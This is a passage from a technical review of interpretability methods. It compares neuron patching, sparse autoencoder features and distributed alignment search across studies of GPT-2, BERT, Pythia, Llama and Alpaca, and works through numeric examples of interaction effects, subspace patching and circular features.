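where Y is the output measure. This equals the effect found by noising minus the effect found by denoising. In the toy case it is −3 for A and B, 0 for C, and +6 for D and E. Redundancy gives a negative interaction and mutual dependence a positive one.

They prove that the joint effect of noising a set of components is the sum of the individual effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. In the toy case, the individual effects in the right-hand column add up to 14. The pair A and B adds 3, because the loss appears only when both are corrupted, and the pair D and E contributes −6, because corrupting both does no more damage than corrupting one. This gives the correct total of 11. Patching neurons individually measures none of the interaction terms.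 We can check every term for five neurons, but 20 neurons have more than a million subsets.

Their main example from a real model is a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that other researchers mapped in 2023. These heads help the model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Head L9H9 had an effect of 2.575 by denoising, the largest of all 144 heads, but an interaction of −2.281 reduced its effect by noising to 0.294. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Denoising, in turn, underrated nine heads that detect repeated names and pass that information on. It ranked them between 19th and 139th because they have little effect unless other heads are working too.

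Interactions also complicate tests of a finished set, because ablating a circuit can do more damage than ablating the whole collection of heads it came from. Corrupting the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped the model when the circuit was intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name when it was corrupted.

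These experiments concern attention heads, but the definitions apply to any component, including neurons. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also show when the interaction should be small. It is limited by how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the rest of the network, and how strongly the function computed by the later layers curves in between. When the prompts differ by a single word, the first two are often small. A ranking of individual effects is much safer for some tasks than for others. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural. The correlation was 0.603 on a gender-bias task, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15 on the sentences about giving.

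### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues were already patching neurons in ranked sets in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". For this prompt, the probabilities were 3.1 and 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They then kept "nurse" but set some of the neurons at that word to their values for "man". Their neurons were coordinates of each layer's overall state, not MLP activations.

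Vig and colleagues concluded that gender bias in GPT-2 small was concentrated in a small share of its neurons. Over 2,873 sentences about professions, the top 4 per cent of neurons had the same effect on the bias as all the neurons together. Most of the remaining neurons added little, and many reduced the effect.

The 4 per cent figure is less striking given where the neurons are. More than half came from the first layer and the word embedding, the vector that enters the first block. Patching the entire embedding of "nurse" must reproduce the full effect, since the rest of the network would then be processing "man". The embedding makes up just under 8 per cent of the coordinates, so a set half that size is a real but modest reduction.

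Vig and colleagues also found that patching all the neurons in GPT-2 small at once had an effect of 112.3, while the neurons' individual effects added up to only 4.0. They took this to mean that neurons reinforce one another.

However, some of the gap comes from the measure. The effect is a proportional change in a ratio, and proportional changes multiply. If each of 100 neurons raises the ratio by 5 per cent, the individual effects add up to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.05 to the power of 100, or about 131. That is an effect of 130, even though the neurons don't interact on the scale of logits. For attention heads, which Vig and colleagues tested on another set of sentences, the individual effects did add up to nearly the joint effect. But the total effect there was only 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and adding or multiplying such small effects gives similar results. They report that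 their results were robust to other measures of bias, but the contrast between 4.0 and 112.3 is weak evidence of interaction inside the network.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made the bolder proposal, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, that a few MLP neurons express each fact stored in a language model. They used BERT, which has 12 blocks with 3,072 MLP neurons each, and had it fill in blanks such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

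Dai and colleagues ranked the neurons using integrated gradients. An ordinary gradient measures only the effect of a very small change, so it can miss a neuron's contribution when the output levels off. Suppose the output rises one-for-one with a neuron's activation up to 1 and then stays flat. For a neuron at 2, the gradient is 0, but setting the neuron to 0 would lower the output by 1. Integrated gradients take the average gradient along the path from 0 to 2, which is 0.5, and multiply it by the distance of 2, which gives the correct answer of 1. Dai and colleagues approximated the average with 20 steps.

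For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. They then kept only the neurons shared by most wordings of the same fact, to remove neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. They adjusted the sharing requirement for each relation until the average was between 2 and 5, so we should not treat that number as a discovery about BERT.

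Their interventions are better evidence. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03 per cent, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 per cent. The same interventions on neurons chosen only for their high activations changed it by just −1.47 and −1.27 per cent. A fact's neurons were also selective, with an average activation of 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, but only 0.019 on texts that mentioned the first half alone.

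Still, a 29 per cent drop would lower a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, leaving much of the model's confidence intact. The four neurons contribute to the answer, but other parts of the network must also support it. Dai and colleagues presented the experiment as a proof of concept and noted that better control of facts spread over more neurons would require larger sets.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) challenges the view that such neurons store knowledge. Dai and colleagues' own figures give some reason for doubt. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, while facts with different relations shared only 0.09. So more than a quarter of a typical fact's neurons also serve another fact of the same kind. Those neurons may help BERT to recognise that a question asks for a capital, or to favour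 the names of cities, without specifying which city. Either role could explain why they raise the probability of "Dublin". Suppressing or amplifying a set of neurons cannot show that it stores the fact itself. That would require patching in the set's activations from a question about another country and getting that country's capital.

### 1,500 neurons or 100 features

By 2024, many researchers had switched from neurons to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made one of the clearest arguments for the change. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked SAE features by their estimated effects on this preference,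 kept the highest-ranked ones and set everything else to its average value.

Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while the same procedure needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In the test of completeness, ablating a few features destroyed the model's performance, but it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. Human raters also found the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

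Marks and colleagues pointed out a weakness in their comparison. Their SAEs left 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the feature circuits could include this remainder as error nodes. An error node is a whole vector, so it isn't fair to count it as one unit alongside a single neuron. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the circuits, while removing those from the attention and MLP parts did less harm.

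In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues tested whether people could put the units to use. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They then interpreted each of the 67 features in the classifier's circuit by hand, using the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is removed. After they ablated the 55 features they judged irrelevant to the profession, accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. They could not do the same with neurons because hardly any were interpretable. Even when they used extra labelled data to choose 55 neurons to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5 per cent.

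However, Marks and colleagues used "neuron" to mean any coordinate of a layer's vector. The neurons in their agreement circuits were coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. They did not test MLP activations.

### A circuit of 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues used the same benchmark and built on the same code, but studied a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also changed where they looked for neurons and how they ranked them. For each of the benchmark's four kinds of sentence, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. They counted the same neuron at two words as two units, since it may play a different role at each.

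They scored every circuit by mean ablation, which leaves the chosen neurons alone and fixes all others of the same type at their average over the dataset. A neuron that has nearly the same value for every sentence, like those that Yavuz found, still has nearly the same effect after mean ablation. A small circuit therefore contains the neurons that distinguish a singular subject from a plural one, but not everything the model needs to produce a verb.

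With integrated gradients as the ranking method, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs that performed equally well, even though Llama has only 4,096 outputs per layer to choose from, compared with 14,336 activations. The down-projection helps explain the difference. If an MLP neuron has an activation of 3 and output weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, it adds 0.6, −0.3 and 1.2 to three coordinates of the output. In a real model, each neuron writes to thousands of coordinates, so the down-projection spreads what one neuron carries over the whole output vector.

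Moving to MLP activations did not quite close the gap with SAE features. To close the rest of it, Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP, which multiplies the change in a neuron between the two prompts by a gradient. RelP takes that gradient from a simplified copy of the model in which some of the nonlinear parts are frozen. For example, one of Llama's nonlinear functions multiplies its input x by a factor that depends on x. At x = 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true slope there is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives an attribution of 2.18, which is more than the function's output. Holding the factor at 0.88 makes the slope 0.88 and the attribution 1.76, which matches the output exactly.

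RelP treats attention weights and normalisation in a similar way. Where the MLP multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the product twice. Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only for ranking and always tested the circuits on the original model. RelP needs only one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten.

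With this ranking, about 200 MLP activations gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A six-token prompt has about 2.75 million such activations, so the circuit contained less than 0.01 per cent of them. It was about as small as the circuits of SAE features, even though the SAE circuits could again include error terms as single units.

This result is consistent with Marks and colleagues' measurements, since Arora and colleagues also found that circuits of MLP outputs are large. But it undermines the broader conclusion that neurons are a poor unit for circuits, because that conclusion rested on coordinates taken after the down-projection, rather than before it, and, to a lesser extent, on a weaker ranking method. The models and SAEs also differed, so we can't say exactly how much each change would have mattered in Pythia-70M.

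Several checks suggest that the finding holds in other set-ups. In Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, MLP activations again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and did about as well as SAE features. MLP activations also remained the sparsest choice when Arora and colleagues ranked neurons without paired prompts, and when the team then also set the excluded neurons to zero instead of their average.

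The problem of interactions doesn't undermine the main claim either. A poor ranking can make a circuit larger than necessary, but Arora and colleagues tested the 200 neurons jointly and on new sentences, so the set works however they ranked the neurons. Interactions do limit how far we can generalise, because agreement is the task on which Vaidvanathan and colleagues found almost no difference between the two rankings of attention heads. On a task with strong backup mechanisms, the same method might need many more neurons or miss important ones.

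### The Texas circuit

Verb agreement could be unusually easy for a small set of neurons to handle, because it is a choice between two outcomes. Arora and colleagues' question about the capital of the state containing Dallas requires more steps. They again used RelP to find the circuit, and picked out six groups of neurons from it: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found matching groups of learned features, rather than neurons, in a different model.

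Arora and colleagues then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but that of another state. This effect is more specific than that of L23/N8079 alone, which makes the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Different groups seem to carry different steps of the reasoning, and researchers can alter one step while the next still works.

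The evidence for the groups is weaker than for the agreement circuit. The hand-picked groups hold only 23 of the circuit's 257 neurons, and the rest have no stated role. Arora and colleagues selected one multiplier for each group from a wide range. The "state" group had no effect on the top answer. Some neurons fit their group only loosely. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The experiment shows that these groups can control the steps in this question, but not that the model handles every question about capitals the same way.

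### What 200 neurons leave unexplained

The first limitation Arora and colleagues name is that a reasonably comprehensive circuit, even if it is a small fraction of the network, contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also needed about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to recover more than 80 per cent of the model's performance on agreement. They call for principled ways to group neurons and for better automatic descriptions. They also note that their code uses the available computing power inefficiently, although it avoids loading SAEs into memory.

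The agreement circuit shows why the automatic descriptions need to improve, since they obscured the sensible roles of two of its neurons. In the sentences about secretaries near cars, one of the most important neurons at the subject was L17/N4140. Its automatic label refers to "words indicating qualities or categories", but when Arora and colleagues read the examples that activate it most, they found plural nouns in several languages, which is what the task requires. The label for another, L19/N12056, mentions the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"), but the examples showed that it responds to plural subjects in English, with the opposite sign.

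They suspected that L19/N12056 also responds to whether a noun phrase is definite, as in "the cars" compared with "cars", and to other signs that a phrase is the subject. The faithfulness score can't settle this, because it measures only the choice between two verb forms. If the neuron does carry those other properties, patching it to change the subject's number changes them too. Adding neurons to the set doesn't help, because patching each one also changes whatever else it carries.

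## The case for linear subspaces

The argument for subspaces starts with the case where two variables share every neuron in a layer. If the variables lie along perpendicular directions, a patch can change one without changing the other by adjusting each neuron by the right amount, which copying whole neurons can't do.

In the interchange interventions that Geiger and colleagues described in 2021, each variable of the proposed algorithm had its own set of neurons, and the sets could not overlap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues dropped that restriction in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) because they saw no reason to assume it in advance. They illustrate the problem with it using a network small enough to check by hand.

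### Two inputs mixed over two neurons

The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each of which is 1 for true or 0 for false. Its two neurons and its output are

h₁ = 0.940x₁ − 0.342x₂
h₂ = 0.342x₁ + 0.940x₂
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8,

and an output above 0 counts as "true". The numbers 0.940 and 0.342 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the first layer rotates the pair of inputs by that angle.

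| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.342 | 0.940 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.940 | 0.342 | −0.52 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.598 | 1.282 | 0.08 | true |

The network is always right. Suppose we guess that the first neuron carries the first input and the second neuron carries the second. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If the first input comes from the source and the second stays as it is in the base, both are true, so the algorithm predicts "true". Patching the first neuron gives

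0.598 + 0.940 − 1.8 = −0.26,

which is "false". Changing the first input from 0 to 1 should raise h₁ by 0.940 and h₂ by 0.342. The patch makes only the first of these changes, and the output ends up 0.342 too low.

Now rotate the layer back by 20 degrees before patching. The new coordinates are

y₁ = 0.940h₁ + 0.342h₂
y₂ = −0.342h₁ + 0.940h₂.

The base has (y₁, y₂) = (0, 1) and the source has (1, 1). Copying y₁ from the source into the base gives (1, 1). Rotating this forward again gives h₁ = 0.940 − 0.342 = 0.598 and h₂ = 0.342 + 0.940 = 1.282, and the output is

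0.598 + 1.282 − 1.8 = 0.08,

which is "true", as the algorithm predicts. The coordinate y₁ always equals the first input and y₂ the second, so the same patch works for all 16 pairs of base and source.

The neuron patch fails on only one of those 16 pairs, the one above, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 15/16, or 0.94. A patch that changed nothing would score 12/16, or 0.75. The one failure is enough to show that the first neuron does not correspond to the first input, but a researcher who saw only the average could easily miss it.

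The example proves that neuron patches can miss a variable that a network carries. But Geiger and colleagues chose the weights to show this, and the network has no nonlinearity that could make its neuron axes special. Experiments are needed to find out how often neuron patches miss such variables in trained networks.

### How distributed alignment search works

Geiger and colleagues call the operation a distributed interchange intervention. It has three steps:

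1. Multiply the base vector and the source vector by the same orthogonal matrix R. Its rows are perpendicular directions of length 1, so each new coordinate is a reading along one direction.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Multiply by the inverse of R to return to the neuron axes, and let the network continue.

With one source, this is the subspace patch described earlier, and the chosen rows of R span the subspace. The intervention can also use several sources, for example by taking one set of coordinates from the first source and another set from the second, while keeping the remaining coordinates from the base.

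In the AND network we knew the right rotation because we could read the weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS) has to learn it. The researcher runs the network on a base and a source, patches with the current R, and compares the network's answer with the one the algorithm predicts. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single predicted answer is

−log(probability the patched network gives to that answer).

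If the patched network gives the predicted answer a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and if a slightly different rotation raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Gradient descent adjusts R over many pairs to minimize the total loss. The network's weights stay frozen, so DAS searches for a variable in the network as it was originally trained.

The researcher still has to choose the algorithm, the layer, and how many dimensions to give each variable. DAS also assumes that each causal variable is represented by some linear subspace, as Bau Lab's *Distributed Alignment Search* states. A low score can therefore mean that the network doesn't represent the variable, that it represents it nonlinearly, or that gradient descent got stuck at a poor rotation.

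Ranking neurons by their individual effects can miss neurons that matter only together. DAS avoids this problem because it adjusts all the directions in a subspace at once and scores the subspace by its joint effect on the output.

### An equality test and an entailment test

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a task that psychologists use to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does:

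(w = x) = (y = z).

Given four objects, the correct answer is true if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The networks trained on this task had 16 or 32 neurons per layer, with a nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero. They answered perfectly, even for objects that were not in the training data.

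The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, first the left and then the right, and compares the two results. Take (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, as the base, and (C, D, E, E), where only the right pair matches, as the source. If a subspace encodes whether the left pair matches, patching it from the source into the base should change the answer from true to false. Running the network on either input alone would not show whether it checks the left pair as a separate step.

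In the first layer of a 16-neuron network, with eight dimensions for each of the two variables, the DAS patches always gave the predicted answer, an IIA of 1.00, where chance is about 0.50. The best groups of neurons found by brute-force search scored 0.60. Geiger and colleagues also converted the learned rotation into the most similar assignment of variables to neurons, which scored 0.73. In the second layer, even DAS scored no more than 0.57, presumably because the network had already begun to merge the two relations into an answer.

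DAS did not give every hypothesis a high score. When Geiger and colleagues used it to search for a variable representing the first object's identity, no layer scored above 0.55, whereas a method that could make any variable appear would have scored higher.

The second task used BERT, fine-tuned on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because a taxi is a kind of car. If both sentences contain "not", the entailment runs the other way. The algorithm needs one variable for whether the first word entails the second, and another for whether the sentences are negated. Geiger and colleagues searched for both variables in the 768 coordinates of the special token BERT uses for its final classification. In layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, the IIA was again 1.00. The nearest neuron-aligned solution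 scored 0.51.

### What the two subspaces contain

The two perfect scores had different causes. Geiger and colleagues froze the first rotation and learned a second one inside the resulting subspace to test whether the variable would split into simpler parts.

The researchers looked for the identity of the first object inside the left-equality subspace and got an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.50 or 0.51. The subspace seems to encode whether two objects match, but not which objects they are. When they looked for word identities inside BERT's entailment subspace, the IIA was 0.97 or 0.98. They concluded that this subspace was a "data structure" holding the two words, although it had at first seemed to encode the relation between them.

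So IIA can be perfect for a variable that the network has not yet computed. If a patch copies information about both "taxi" and "car" into the base run, a later layer can work out the relation between them. The BERT result shows that the subspace contains enough information to determine whether one word entails the other, and that later layers use what it contains. It doesn't show that layer 9 represents entailment itself. The equality result is stronger evidence for the proposed algorithm because it held up in the second search.

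A practical argument for subspaces is that researchers can break one down further with the same method that found it, and sometimes correct their first description by doing so. Whether the network normally relies on such a subspace is a separate dispute, and part of the evidence comes from tests of DAS on untrained networks.

The paper's tables give the best IIA from three runs, measured on the pairs used to train the rotation. This hardly matters for the equality network, because its 16-dimensional rotation has 120 adjustable angles and Geiger and colleagues trained it on 640,000 examples, which it could not have memorised. But they trained BERT's 768-dimensional rotation, which has almost 295,000 angles, on 24,000 examples at most, so scores on separate pairs would be considerably more informative for BERT.

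### A weak opponent

The comparison with neurons is less convincing than the figures suggest, because the brute-force search tried only groups of neighbouring neurons, such as neurons 1 to 8 or 2 to 9. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the neurons that carry a variable to be neighbours. In BERT, the search tried only five starting positions for these groups.

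The search missed better groups in the equality network: it scored 0.60, while the neuron-aligned version of the learned rotation scored 0.73. That version was made by matching the direction and neuron with the largest entry in the rotation matrix, removing both and repeating, so it was not a search for the best neurons either.

An exhaustive comparison was feasible for the smallest network, where there are 12,870 ways to divide 16 neurons into eight for the left relation and eight for the right. Geiger and colleagues tested 32 alignments in 31 seconds, so testing all 12,870 would take about three and a half hours. For groups of 16 out of 32 neurons, they estimated about 600 million seconds, or 19 years, and BERT would take vastly longer. A better baseline for these larger networks would need a more efficient search than testing every alignment.

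Another flaw in the BERT comparison is that the preprint's BERT table lists the same nine brute-force scores as its equality table, which looks like a copying error. Those scores are therefore not evidence about BERT's neurons. The remaining BERT result is the neuron-aligned rotation's score of 0.51. It shows that aligning this particular rotation with the neuron axes loses almost everything, but another set of neurons might still score well.

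The experiments therefore show that DAS finds subspaces with large and specific effects, but not how much of the advantage would remain in a comparison with the best available sets of neurons.

### Finding the size as well as the rotation

DAS needs a size for each subspace, so a researcher who doesn't know the right one has to try several. A layer of 1,024 dimensions has 1,024 possible sizes. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns the size.

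They number the rotated coordinates and give each variable a stretch of them between two boundaries. During training, coordinate k takes a share of its value from the source and the rest from the base. The share is

sigmoid((k − start)/β) × sigmoid((end − k)/β),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the stretch starts at 0 and ends at 3, and β is 1. Coordinate 2 then takes 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.64 of its value from the source, and coordinate 5 takes 0.12. Because these shares change smoothly as the boundaries move, gradient descent can adjust the boundaries along with the rotation. Wu and colleagues gradually lower β. At 0.1, the shares for the same two coordinates are practically 1 and 0, and for the final test they round every share to one or the other.

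They applied the method to Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, tuned to follow instructions. The instruction was to say yes only if something costs between two given amounts, and otherwise no. Alpaca answered correctly 85 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms that would all solve the task:

- check whether the price is above the lower limit, and leave the rest for later;
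- check the price against the lower limit and the upper limit separately, then combine the results;
- find the midpoint of the two limits and compare the price's distance from it with half the width of the range;
- keep the pair of limits together and compare the price with them at the end.

The second algorithm predicts what happens when a patch changes only one check. For example, the base input might have a price of 9.50 and a range from 1.30 to 8.55. The price passes the lower check and fails the upper one, so the answer is no. The source input might have a price of 5.00 and a range from 3.00 to 7.00, so both checks pass. Patching only the upper check from the source into the base should change the base answer to yes, although 9.50 is still outside the base range.

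For the first two algorithms, the boundary checks, the highest IIA matched or exceeded Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85. For the other two it peaked at about 0.72. With a random rotation in place of the learned one, the first pair scored about 0.50 and the second pair about 0.60. If we count the random baseline as 0 and the model's accuracy as 1, the boundary checks reach 1 and the other two algorithms reach about 0.5, which is clearly worse but far from a complete failure.

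One of the first two algorithms is part of the other, so the two are compatible. Wu and colleagues reported the best of three runs because gradient descent can get stuck at a poor rotation, and the best run comes closest to the best possible alignment. The alignment persisted when they changed the inputs and the instructions, which makes a chance fit less likely.

The Alpaca experiment searched the residual stream, which has 4,096 coordinates per token, while the compact neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama were made of MLP activations. Both results can be right, because a variable may need a rotation to isolate it in the residual stream and still depend on a modest number of MLP neurons.

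Subspaces are also useful for comparing networks. Neuron 12 in one network has no counterpart in another, even if both have learned the same task. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) learns an invertible linear transformation for each of two networks and uses these to patch a variable from one network's subspace into the other's. He reports successful transfers of specific causal variables. Such transfers are a demanding test of whether two networks represent a variable in equivalent ways, and they would rarely succeed if the networks were matched neuron by neuron.

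### What a large subspace still localises

Saying that a single direction carries a variable is a precise claim, because it means that one number, the projection onto that direction, encodes the variable. A 256-dimensional subspace is a third of BERT's 768-dimensional state, so finding a variable there is harder to interpret. Geiger and colleagues tried subspaces of different sizes, patching two variables in each case, and their results give some idea of how accuracy depends on size.

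| Task and layer | Neurons in the layer | Dimensions per variable | Share of the layer per variable | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, layer 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% | 0.88 |
| Equality, layer 1 | 16 | 2 | 13% | 0.97 |
| Equality, layer 1 | 16 | 8 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Equality, layer 1 | 32 | 2 | 6% | 0.93 |
| Equality, layer 1 | 32 | 4 | 13% | 0.97 |
| Equality, layer 1 | 32 | 16 | 50% | 0.99 |
| Entailment and negation, layer 9 | 768 | 64 | 8% | 0.96 |
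| Entailment and negation, layer 9 | 768 | 128 | 17% | 0.99 |
| Entailment and negation, layer 9 | 768 | 256 | 33% | 1.00 |

In the smallest network, using one direction per variable raises the score about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect. That row is better evidence of a compact encoding than the perfect score two rows below it, because there the two eight-dimensional subspaces fill the entire layer.

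A true-or-false variable needs only one dimension in principle, so the other 255 need an explanation. Some may repeat the same information. Some may carry other variables from which later layers can compute the true-or-false one, as the word identities did in BERT. Others may have no effect on the task, and including them doesn't lower IIA, because copying an inert coordinate doesn't change the answer.

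A subspace can't grow to fill the whole layer, because some information has to stay in the base. In the AND network, let the base be (0, 0) and the source (1, 1). If only the first input comes from the source, the answer should be false, but swapping both coordinates also brings in the second input and makes the output true. A large subspace can therefore still localise a variable by separating it from the others, even when it doesn't confine that variable to a small part of the layer. In the 16-neuron equality network, the left relation occupies half of the dimensions, but a patch can replace it without disturbing the right relation.

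Even this limited claim no longer holds if the algorithm needs nothing else from the base. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) give a clear example in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, and used DAS to look for seven variables: the three numbers, their three pairwise sums, and the total. They searched the residual stream at all six prompt tokens together, which has 6 × 768 = 4,608 dimensions, and tried subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions.

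With 256 dimensions, under 6 per cent of the whole, the total had a perfect IIA in every layer. X, Y and Z also had high scores as separate variables in layers 1 to 4, so GPT-2 had not yet added them up in those layers. The total still scored perfectly there because it fixes the answer by itself. The algorithm therefore predicts the source's answer every time, and any patch that moves enough information about all three numbers will pass. For that reason, Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model. They take its score to mean only that 256 dimensions are enough to carry the effect of the inputs on the output.

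The partial sums were more informative because their predictions are easier to prove wrong. A patch of X + Y has to replace two numbers and leave the third unchanged. In the middle layers, X + Y was more accurate than the other two partial sums. This fits GPT-2's architecture, in which information from X is available at Y but information from Z is not. None of the three partial sums was fully accurate, though, and by layer 11 only the total remained.

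The results were stable from 64 to 256 dimensions, so the partial sums did not fall short because the subspaces had too few dimensions. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the model represents different quantities for different inputs, and they proposed combining several algorithms and choosing between them based on the input. Some inputs may then have no intermediate variable at all. The combined account can reach a higher IIA, but only by explaining fewer inputs. Reporting only the accuracy would leave out how many inputs the account explains, just as reporting only a high score leaves out the size of the subspace.

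### Variables that need more than one dimension

Sometimes the variable itself needs more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle. If a layer placed them on a line from Monday at 1 to Sunday at 7, Sunday and Monday would be the farthest apart, even though Monday follows Sunday. On a circle, which takes two dimensions, each day is the same distance from the next, and moving forward by a number of days is a rotation.

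If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 in a plane, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). The first coordinate alone can't identify a day, since Tuesday shares its 0.62 with Sunday, and Friday shares its −0.90 with Thursday. If the base input has Tuesday and the source input has Friday, patching only the first coordinate gives (−0.90, 0.78), which lies outside the circle and is closest to Thursday. Patching both coordinates gives Friday. No other single direction works for every pair of days, because the days' positions vary along both dimensions of the plane.

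Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, set out to find such cases in language models. Two dimensions are not enough to make a feature two-dimensional in their sense, since it might be two simpler features side by side. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts in either of two ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that knowing one says nothing about the other. Latitude and longitude might split like this.
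- The parts are never active together. Breeds of dog might split like this, if each breed has a direction of its own and a text is about one breed at a time.

A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible. The circle of days is irreducible because, however we rotate the axes, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to one or two values, and both coordinates are usually active.

Real activations are too noisy for an exact test, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The second score is the largest share of points that fall in a thin band around some straight line. A high share suggests that one part is often inactive. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index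 and a low second score.

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find candidates, even though an SAE describes everything in one-dimensional directions. Two directions could span the plane that contains the days of the week, but most days would then activate both, and SAE training penalises each active direction. The penalty is lower if the SAE learns many directions around the circle and activates one at a time. Neighbouring directions are then similar, so they clustered the learned directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

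In GPT-2 small, they found days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, they found the days and months. For the days in GPT-2, both scores suggested an irreducible feature compared with typical clusters.

A model may not use a geometric shape found in its activations. Engels and colleagues mention earlier researchers who found that the numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U in a model's activations, but concluded that the arrangement was not causal. Engels and colleagues therefore also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B during tasks that require counting forward through days or months. They report that the models use the circles for this arithmetic, and describe the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

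If that is right, a catalogue of single directions would list several directions for the days of the week and miss the circle that connects them, much as a catalogue of neurons misdescribes the AND network. Engels and colleagues point out that the feature is still linear in the broader sense that it lies within a low-dimensional subspace. They propose that a layer's state is a sum of many such features, each in its own small subspace and nearly perpendicular to the others. On that view, two dimensions are justified for the days because one would lose information. Using 256 dimensions for a true-or-false variable needs a similar justification, and a high IIA cannot show that fewer dimensions would lose information.

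## Does the network itself favour the neuron axes?

Distributed alignment search gives a neuron's own axis no preference over other directions. This is a fair starting point only if the network also treats all directions alike, which depends on the operations it applies between one set of weights and the next.

### Rotating a layer

Suppose a layer of two neurons holds (1, −1), and a later neuron reads it with weights 3 and 1. The reading is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2. If we rotate the layer by 45 degrees, it holds (1.41, 0). If we rotate the weights the same way, they become (1.41, 2.83), and the reading is 1.41 × 1.41 + 2.83 × 0, which is still 2.

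The same trick works for every input and every rotation. If the first weights W turn the input x into Wx, and the next weights V turn that into VWx, we can replace W with RW and V with VR⁻¹. The output is then

VR⁻¹RWx = VWx,

so nothing has changed. The two networks compute the same function, but a variable that sits on one neuron in the first may be spread over many neurons in the second. We could rotate the AND network described earlier back by 20 degrees in this way. Each neuron would then carry one input, and nobody could tell the difference from the outputs.

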